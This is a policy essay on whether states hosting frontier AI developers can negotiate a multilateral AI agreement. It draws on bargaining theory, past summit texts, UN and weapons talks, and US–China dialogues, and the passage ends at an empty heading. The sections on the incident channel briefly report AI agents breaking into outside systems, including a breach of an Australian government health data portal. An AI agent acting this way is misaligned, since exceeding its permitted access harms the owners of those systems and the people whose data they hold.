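# When the states that host frontier AI developers can negotiate a multilateral agreement

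## What makes an agreement negotiable, and which states must be in it

A multilateral agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would commit three or more governments to common rules on building, testing or using the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a hotline for AI accidents to a ban on training models above a fixed size. The governments that matter most are the host states, which have legal authority over a frontier developer or over the data centres where one trains its models. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

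An agreement among host states is negotiable when at least one text exists that every necessary party would prefer to having no agreement and could get its own institutions to approve. A necessary party is a state whose absence would defeat the agreement's purpose. A forecast made before talks begin therefore requires a list of these states and some idea of what each would accept and what each could get past its own legislature, army or ruling party.

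### Talking, agreeing, taking effect

Governments first have to agree to negotiate. The proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons has hardly passed this stage, since a Geneva conference accepted a negotiating mandate in 1995 but no sustained negotiation followed. Governments then have to agree on a text, and the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed at this stage. Finally, enough of them have to approve the text for it to take effect, which still hasn't happened with the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996.

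The United States and China have so far only talked about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements after their September summit, which included a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Before the November round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

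None of this obliges either side to negotiate a text, and the United States rejects a text that would restrict AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, or anything else that could control it or hold it back, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The hurdles therefore have to be judged for a particular agreement, because two governments that are willing to discuss a hotline may refuse to open talks on a training limit.

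### The range in which a deal can fall

Suppose that two host states, A and B, are bargaining only over how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each side's large data centres. A distrusts B and would rather have no agreement than accept fewer than 12 visits. B worries about espionage and will accept no more than 20. These figures are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept. Any number from 12 to 20 is better for both than no agreement, so this range is the zone of possible agreement. Bargaining determines which number in the range they settle on. If B's limit were 8, the zone would be empty, and even skilled diplomats could not reach an agreement.

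Governments hide their reservation points because A will get no better than 12 if it admits that 12 is its limit. These points also change, because each depends on how bad the government thinks having no agreement would be. If B's leaders came to fear an accident in a foreign laboratory, their limit might rise from 8 to 15 without any new argument from A.

Adding a second issue can also open a zone. B might accept 15 visits in return for advanced chips that A's export rules now block, but only if B wants the chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese orders for it were few (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, offering more H200s would win very little in return, though offering a better chip might win more.

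### Putnam's two tables

So far each government has been treated as one person with one limit. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) dropped that assumption and described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with parties, agencies and interest groups at home at another. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other. The same text has to be accepted at both tables, so any change made at home reopens the talks abroad.

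Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision that a government needs to endorse or carry out a deal. The decision need not involve a vote or be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty, as the constitution was then interpreted. The concept therefore applies to China as well as the United States, though outsiders will find China's domestic decision-making much harder to observe.

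A government's win-set is all the terms it could get approved at home. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap, and larger ones are more likely to. But a smaller win-set can strengthen a government's bargaining position. Suppose A will accept no fewer than 12 inspections, and a simple majority in B's legislature would accept up to 20. If B's constitution requires a larger majority, which will accept only 15, the range of possible deals shrinks from 12–20 to 12–15. B loses only the outcomes it liked least, and its negotiator can truthfully say that anything above 15 would fail at home. But if B requires unanimity and one legislator will accept no more than 10, no deal is possible. Putnam illustrates the same sequence with a diagram, and credits the economist Thomas Schelling with recognizing both the bargaining advantage and the risk of stalemate nearly thirty years earlier.

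Both effects appear in real negotiations. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy sixty-seven senators. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but London or Buenos Aires rejected each one, and it eventually became clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

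One cause of a small win-set is that people at home would lose little without an agreement, so they reject more texts. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries, the United States above all, to make fewer agreements for this reason and to bargain harder over those they do make. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues similarly about AI in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He says the United States could mostly use state or federal law to change how its developers behave, so it needs little from other countries. That holds for American models but less well for foreign ones. Bessent himself complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, though his remedy was a longer American lead.

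Division within a country can make an agreement easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of constituents want text X and would rather have nothing than text Y, 45 percent want Y and would rather have nothing than X, and the remaining 10 percent prefer either text to nothing. Each text then beats no agreement by 55 to 45. If 90 percent want X or nothing, only X can pass. The best evidence for this is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus, Japan to pursue faster growth and the United States to free its oil prices. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. To judge whether a state might accept an AI agreement, one should therefore look for a faction that wants the text for its own reasons, as well as at the government's official position.

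A narrow win-set also makes a government's signature less credible. A government may break its word because it gains by cheating, or because it cannot get its own institutions to approve what it promised. Putnam calls the second involuntary defection, and thinks the fear of it can be as fatal to cooperation as the fear of cheating. Foreign governments know that 34 of the 100 United States senators can block a treaty, because approval requires a two-thirds vote.

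The scheme is weak as a forecasting tool because one can explain any failure afterward by saying that the win-sets did not overlap. Putnam notes that negotiators who knew the win-sets for certain would never bring home an agreement that would be rejected. A useful forecast has to estimate the win-sets from evidence available before the outcome, such as past votes, existing laws and what leaders have publicly ruled out.

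The win-sets also change over time. Leicht argues that governments are still starting to pay attention to AI and reorder their priorities each time they do, as happened when the European Union's AI Act turned from a technical file into a political fight and almost failed. A zone of agreement that exists when talks open may therefore disappear before anyone signs. For this reason, Leicht expects only narrow deals made in reaction to events, like the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and America had little need for more ships. The strong claim that no large AI power has a reason to advance terms the others could accept seems a little too strong after the September summit, at least for something as modest as a hotline. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to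 the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Which states host frontier developers

In late 2026, the list of states that must be in the agreement starts with the United States and China, which are far ahead of the others. They account for nearly all of the estimated training computation in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses data to August 2026 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reports that American organisations released 50 landmark models in 2025, Chinese ones 31, South Korean ones 5, and Canadian, French and British ones one each. The Next Web (2026) gives China 30 from the same index. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent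 in March 2026.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each model to the country of its main organisation. This rule is sensible, but it hides shared authority. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent. The dataset also includes models that cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars to train, far below the frontier, so a state can appear in it without hosting a frontier developer.

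The location of the machines also affects which states an agreement needs. The map in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows that the United States had the most data centres in 2025, followed by China, with relatively high numbers in Canada, Russia, Australia, Brazil and parts of Europe. The map covers data centres in general, so it is a better guide to where training could take place than to where it does. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. A Chinese developer that trains on rented machines in a third state is partly subject to that state's law, which makes that state a host for the purposes of some agreements.

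### The list changes with the subject

The necessary parties can be found by asking, for each state, whether the agreement would still work without it, and for how long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier training, applied this test to such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but even if they are well off, the United States and China are necessary from the first day, and other states become necessary as time passes.

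An incident channel between two governments is far less demanding. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. No third state has to do anything, but the channel leaves out other victims, such as Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

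| Subject of the agreement | Necessary parties | What their absence would do |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | The United States and China | Leave one side without warning |
| Human control over major military operations | The United States and China, and in time other major military powers | Give the parties a reason to drop the promise |
| Common tests before a model's release | States whose developers are at or near the frontier | Let comparable models out untested |
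| Limit on the size of training runs | The United States, China, chip-supplying states, and later any state able to host a large run | Move the training elsewhere |

States are already negotiating over military AI. Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That promise has some value between two rivals even if no other state makes it, but it is less certain that either would keep it against a third power that had not made it. Wider talks have gone badly, and Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points to research on how hard states have found it to agree on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

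### Two states, several, or all

A bilateral agreement has two parties. A plurilateral agreement has a limited group of parties, though others can often join later. A universal agreement is open to every state and is meant to include them all. Natorski takes the usual definition of multilateralism from the political scientist John Ruggie: three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles of proper conduct for a class of actions. A deal between only the United States and China is not multilateral under that definition.

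An agreement between a few states can still be the way to start, because each added state brings another win-set that the text has to fit. In the inspections example, A needs at least 12 and B allows up to 20. If state C joins and allows at most 13, only 12 or 13 inspections would be acceptable to all three. If D also joins and allows at most 11, no number is acceptable to all four. If C and D are not yet necessary parties, A and B lose little by settling first and recruiting them later.

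Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an executive council, limit how many states must consent to changes, and bring in other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where needed, imposing sanctions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a loose precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it to a disarmament conference in 1967.

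Whether other states can join a deal between the two rivals depends largely on how it is written. A third government could adopt a ceiling on training computation as it stands, but an understanding between two presidents gives other states nothing to sign. A text that suits the two rivals may also suit few other states, since each has to reach agreement at home. Leicht doubts that middle powers have much leverage over either rival, which suggests that they would have little part in writing the terms.

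### The conditions, in the order of testing

1. Converging interests: each necessary party prefers some common text to no agreement, given what it expects the others to do.
2. The capability gap: the distance between leader and follower leaves neither side convinced that it would do better by racing on.
3. Domestic rules: the parties' own laws on frontier AI are close enough that a common text would not force any of them to start afresh.
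4. Exporters of capital and technology: the states whose firms invest abroad, or sell chips, models and computing services there, gain more from shared terms than from undercutting one another.
5. Verification: each party can detect a serious breach early enough to respond before it loses its position.
6. Participation: enough other states join, and stay, that restraint does not simply move development somewhere else.
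7. Approval at home: each government can get the text past its own institutions and keep it in force afterwards.

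## What governments have agreed about AI so far, and in what legal form

Governments hide the worst terms they would accept, so outsiders have to infer them. Some of the best evidence is in the texts governments have already signed or refused. By December 2026 these include four summit declarations, one treaty, several United Nations resolutions, a mandate for talks on autonomous weapons and a series of understandings between the United States and China. Nearly all of them leave governments free to continue what they were already doing.

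### Treaties, declarations, resolutions and readouts

A treaty binds a state in international law, normally once the state has ratified it. A state that has signed but not ratified is obliged only not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it decides whether to ratify. A political declaration creates no legal duty, so a government that breaks one loses reputation and perhaps the other side's cooperation. UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states, though the Assembly can also set up and fund UN bodies. A readout is weaker still, because it is one government's summary of a meeting and the other government may publish a different one.

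An agreement's legal form affects which deals a government can get approved at home. An American president needs the votes of 67 senators for a treaty but can sign a declaration without a Senate vote. *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson 1991) lists avoiding ratification as one advantage of informal agreements, along with speed and ease of revision. The drawback is that the next president can easily abandon an informal commitment.

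A legally binding agreement does not necessarily demand much of its parties. A treaty may require them only to consult each other, while a non-binding declaration could in principle cap training runs.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which did not require them to change any laws. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to cooperate in identifying the risks. They also backed a shared scientific report on AI safety.

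At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further and agreed to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would count as severe. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. This was the most demanding promise from any of the summits, and it came from companies rather than states. Later that year, nine countries and the European Union started a network of government AI safety institutes, without China.

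In Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, although the statement would not have obliged them to do anything specific. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The United States wanted less governance in the text, while Britain seems to have wanted more.

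The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, which covers access to AI, skills and economic benefit, and relies on voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of endorsers had roughly tripled since the Bletchley summit, and the focus had moved from catastrophic harm to spreading AI's benefits.

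### The Council of Europe's treaty

The only treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

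A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. It must also have a system for assessing and reducing the risks that AI poses to all three. For other private companies, each state may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", latitude that American negotiators had pressed for. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research on systems not yet in use is also mostly exempt.

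These exceptions cover most of what would worry one host state about another, such as a large training run in a private laboratory or a model built for an army. The convention takes effect three months after only five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, so it can become binding law without any major host state. The number of ratifications is therefore weak evidence of the prospects for an agreement on frontier AI unless the United States has ratified.

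### Resolutions, a scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions on AI, an American one in March on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, so neither country formally opposed the other's text.

The Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly assessment. Their mandate covers only non-military AI, and they may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others. Its first two sessions are set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

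The United States had tolerated the panel until February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel an overreach. A majority that creates such a body over the objection of the leading host state still cannot make that state's developers do anything.

Despite its support for the UN, China did not join the world leaders who proposed controls on AI in September 2026, and neither did the United States, according to a headline carried in UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026).

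### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without a human approving each strike. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. States disagree over whether to add a protocol with specific bans and limits (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

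The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, diplomats said in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

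On 21 November, the delegates agreed to give the experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend what legal nature it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports both reactions. Both seem fair, because the parties have moved from discussion to drafting but still haven't resolved whether the instrument should be binding.

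The Red Cross also reminded governments that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. The lack of a negotiating mandate in Geneva, despite that vote, is due as much to the Geneva forum's consensus rule as to any change of opinion. The willing states could negotiate their own treaty outside that forum, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and an agreement on AI weapons without them would exclude the states whose weapons matter most.

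A separate series of conferences on military AI has aimed only at voluntary principles. At its meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the principles, but the United States and China did not.

### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The United States and China have had more success bilaterally. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own readout, and there was no joint document. Little further cooperation on AI followed until the spring of 2026, according to the AFP report in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

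Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's summary of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mentions 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but not AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

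Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that the atmosphere might be better if the two sides left disputes such as American chip exports to separate meetings. That might make the talks easier to start, but it might also make a bargain harder to reach, because the talks would exclude the concession China is most likely to want.

### The September summit and the incident channel

The economic negotiators discussed AI first. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi met Trump at the White House four days later.

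The United States and China "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the incident channel, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese state media confirmed the hotline, UNN reported. The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

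The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, no definition of an incident and no list of what each side would tell the other, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted that month. Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything touching nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. The two governments would have had reason to use the channel this year under Triolo's threshold, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, but might not have reason to use it for years under Chan's.

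Washington and Beijing had agreed to have a channel, but it does not appear to have been working when the leaders met again. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November, two months after the summit, that the details were due in the coming days.

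### Shenzhen, and what is planned for Miami

Presidents Xi and Trump met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

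Bessent disclosed the understanding on military decisions to CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in such decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese account was more general. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Global Times reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control.

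Bessent's version is the more specific of the two, but it is still vague. He first referred to any military decision, then only to major operations, and he did not define "major". A human can also be involved in an operation without choosing its targets, so an army could keep the promise and still use weapons that select their own targets once an officer had ordered the attack. This probably explains how the United States could welcome the understanding on a Friday and resist binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same night.

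Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters listed tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting, but not AI. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). An AI item could still be added through the action plan. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as agricultural trade, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls.

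### The two official positions

In his Shenzhen speech, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and said the United States would not let it happen. He described the technology as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed very careful handling, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Together with Bessent's statements, this amounts to a fairly consistent position. Washington will talk to Beijing about accidents, testing and misuse by third parties, but it will not accept an outside limit on what American companies build.

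Xi asked in Shenzhen for more communication and coordination. At the White House in September, he had said that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The quoted phrase reads like a complaint about American export controls. Guo said that Beijing also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

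Xi's tone is more welcoming than Trump's, but like Trump, he has named no limit that his own country's developers would have to respect. China, in second place, also loses little by asking the United States to coordinate. The two governments' positions overlap on human control, warnings of accidents and keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. They conflict over whether any international body should have authority, and neither government has yet had to say what it would give up.

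### The record by subject, form and membership

| Agreement | Subject | Form | United States | China | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | Declaration | Joined | Joined | Cooperate on research |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk | Declaration | Joined | Did not sign | Work on defining thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declaration | Refused | Joined | Nothing specific |
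| New Delhi, 2026 | Access and economic benefit | Declaration | Joined | Joined | Voluntary projects |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Treaty | Signed | Outside | After ratification, manage risks, mainly in public use |
| General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Trustworthy AI and capacity-building | Recommendations | Accepted | Accepted | Nothing binding |
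| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Yearly scientific assessment | UN body | Voted against its members | In favour | Nothing binding |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Military AI | Declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Follow voluntary principles |
| Geneva weapons mandate, 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Consensus decision | Accepted, after opposing binding rules | Accepted | Develop an instrument by 2028 |
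| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Nuclear launch decisions | Separate readouts | Joined | Joined | Keep humans in control |
| Dialogue and channel, 2026 | AI risks and incidents | Official statements | Joined | Joined | Meet, and set up the channel |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Major military operations | Bessent's account | Joined, by that account | Joined, by that account | Involve a human |

The table lists no agreement in which the United States and China both accept a legal duty that limits how they develop AI. Those that both have joined call for talks, study or keeping a human in charge. On military AI, the two seem to prefer agreeing with each other to joining a larger group. Neither endorsed the principles in A Coruña, but according to Bessent they agreed on something similar in Shenzhen nine months later.

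American positions also change with the presidency. Biden's government signed the Seoul texts and the convention. Trump's government refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the UN panel, but it signed the New Delhi declaration, which shows that it will still sign a summit declaration when it likes the subject. A forecast based on American signatures from 2023 and 2024 would therefore overstate what Washington will accept today.

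### Do states sign only what costs them little?

Lawyers had long observed that governments keep most of their treaties, and that punishment is rarely the reason. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, among others, concluded in the early 1990s that enforcement mattered less than help, clear rules and persuasion. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high largely because governments choose treaties that require little of them. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger gains but also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishment.

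In an invented example, two host states each promise to cancel *d* large training runs a year. Each gains 6 units for every run the other cancels and loses *d*² units by cancelling its own. The loss grows faster than *d* because each state cancels its least valuable runs first. The agreement is worth 6*d* − *d*² units a year to each state, which is 5 units for a shallow agreement to cancel one run and 9 for a deep agreement to cancel three. A state that cheats undetected for a year avoids losing *d*² units, which is 1 unit in the shallow agreement and 9 in the deep one.

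If the other state discovers this and suspends the agreement for six months, the cheating state loses 2.5 units in the shallow case, which is more than it saved, and 4.5 in the deep case, which is half of what it saved. A mild penalty is therefore enough to sustain the shallow agreement, and states would comply perfectly with an agreement to cancel no runs. The deep agreement needs a suspension of more than a year, even though both states would be better off with it.

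Much of what governments have agreed about AI fits this argument. The 2022 American nuclear policy already kept a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Biden gave up nothing in Lima. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention a month after its own, stricter AI Act had entered into force. Britain had set up a government taskforce on frontier AI before it sent out invitations to the Bletchley summit. If all of them keep these promises, that will be weak evidence that they would keep one that required them to change what they do.

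The argument explains refusals less well. The Paris statement and the UN panel required almost nothing of states, yet the United States rejected both. Governments evidently object to statements of principle as well as to duties, perhaps because a principle they accept can later be used against them. Light requirements therefore make a signature more likely but don't guarantee it. The argument also risks circularity, since one can call any agreement shallow once states have signed it. A fair test has to use earlier laws and plans to establish what each state would have done anyway, as American nuclear policy allows in the case of Lima.

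### Do light agreements grow heavier?

On a more hopeful view, an agreement with few obligations is a first step toward a stronger one. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argued that softer forms of agreement let governments learn about a problem and about each other before they commit. The usual example is the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little of its parties beyond research and cooperation, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and later amendments phased most of them out. The climate convention of 1992 had a similar design, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed it, and global emissions kept rising.

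A first agreement with light obligations can therefore be followed by either outcome. In the ozone case, the costs and benefits changed between the two texts because scientists reported the hole over Antarctica and manufacturers came to see substitutes as practical. This history is consistent with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. The framework gave governments a forum for negotiating stronger commitments once they wanted them, but it probably didn't create that desire.

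The AI summits have gained participants, but their agreements have become weaker. Seoul's work on severe-risk thresholds was the natural starting point for a stronger agreement, but neither Paris nor New Delhi turned it into a common limit. The weapons talks have advanced from discussion in 2014 to a mandate to develop an instrument in 2026, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

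Relations between Washington and Beijing are the better evidence that commitments on AI can grow. The promise of human control now covers major military operations as well as nuclear launches, according to Bessent. The dialogue has also produced a plan for an incident channel, and it has survived a change of American president. But the legal form is no firmer, and it is hard to name a military operation that either government has cancelled because of the promise.

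The incident channel could test whether the two governments are ready for a more demanding agreement. A first report of a serious failure in one of a government's own laboratories would be better evidence of readiness than another declaration with ninety signatures. It would give the government's main rival embarrassing and possibly useful information, which the government would be unlikely to share without the agreement. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

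## Testing whether national interests converge

The US and Chinese governments both say they want to avoid AI accidents, but a government can want that and still refuse to slow its own developers. Interests converge on a limit only if every necessary party would be better off with it than without it. To test this, an analyst can estimate how each government would fare if both raced, if both held back and if only one raced. Even rough numbers help show whether the two governments want the same outcome and what might keep them from reaching it.

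### What each state gets from racing and from restraint

In a hypothetical case, two states can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10 units of wealth and power, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither pulls ahead. Racing also risks a disaster in which each state would lose D units. The probability of disaster is 8 percent if one state races, 10 percent if both do and zero if neither does.

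A state that races alone can therefore expect 10 − 0.08D, while the state that holds back can expect −10 − 0.08D. Each state can expect −0.1D if both race and gets zero if both hold back.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 | −10 | −18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 200 | 0 | −6 | −20 | −26 | Assurance game |
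| 600 | 0 | −38 | −60 | −58 | Restraint always best |

With D at 100, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other does, each does better by racing. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −10 instead of −18 if the other races. Both therefore race and lose 10, although both would prefer that they both hold back.

With D at 200, racing alone yields −6, so a state that trusts the other to hold back will hold back too. A state that expects the other to race will still race, because racing yields −20 and holding back yields −26. This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With D at 600, a state does better by holding back whatever the other does.

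If the other state holds back, racing is the better choice only when 0.08D is less than 10, meaning D is below 125. If the other state is already racing, joining in avoids the 10-unit loss from falling behind but adds two percentage points to the risk. Joining is therefore better only when 0.02D is less than 10, meaning D is below 500.

These results depend on how much risk the second racer adds. If a lone racer created a risk of 4 percent instead of 8, a state with D at 200 would race when the other held back and hold back when the other raced. Each state would then try to convince the other that it was committed to racing, as in a game of chicken.

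The example also leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI. Suppose racing brought a state 5 extra units from better medicine and faster growth, whatever the other state did. With D at 40, each state would get 1 if both raced and 0 if both held back. No agreement to hold back could then benefit both states. Political scientists call this situation deadlock. Better inspections would not help, because neither government would want the agreement.

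### When one government fears disaster more

The two governments may also disagree about D. Suppose state A puts it at 100 and state B at 300. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it expects A to race, so it races too and loses 30 instead of 34. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but only A would be tempted to break an agreement on it. Inspections of A would therefore matter much more than inspections of B.

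If B's D rises to 600, B will hold back even if A races, so A can race alone and gain 2. An agreement that both hold back would give A nothing, less than it gets already. But B loses 58 while A races, so it could pay A to stop, and any payment worth between 2 and 58 would leave both better off. B's greater fear has weakened its bargaining position because it can no longer credibly threaten to race.

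In practice, D is the harm a government believes a disaster would do to it, and Leicht thinks governments' beliefs about AI differ widely. He points to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He argues that governments that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over their tier, but he saw little sign of this. His example dates from early 2025. Governments have paid more attention to AI since then, but they could still disagree about how much an agreement is worth.

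### Deterring breaches or giving reassurance

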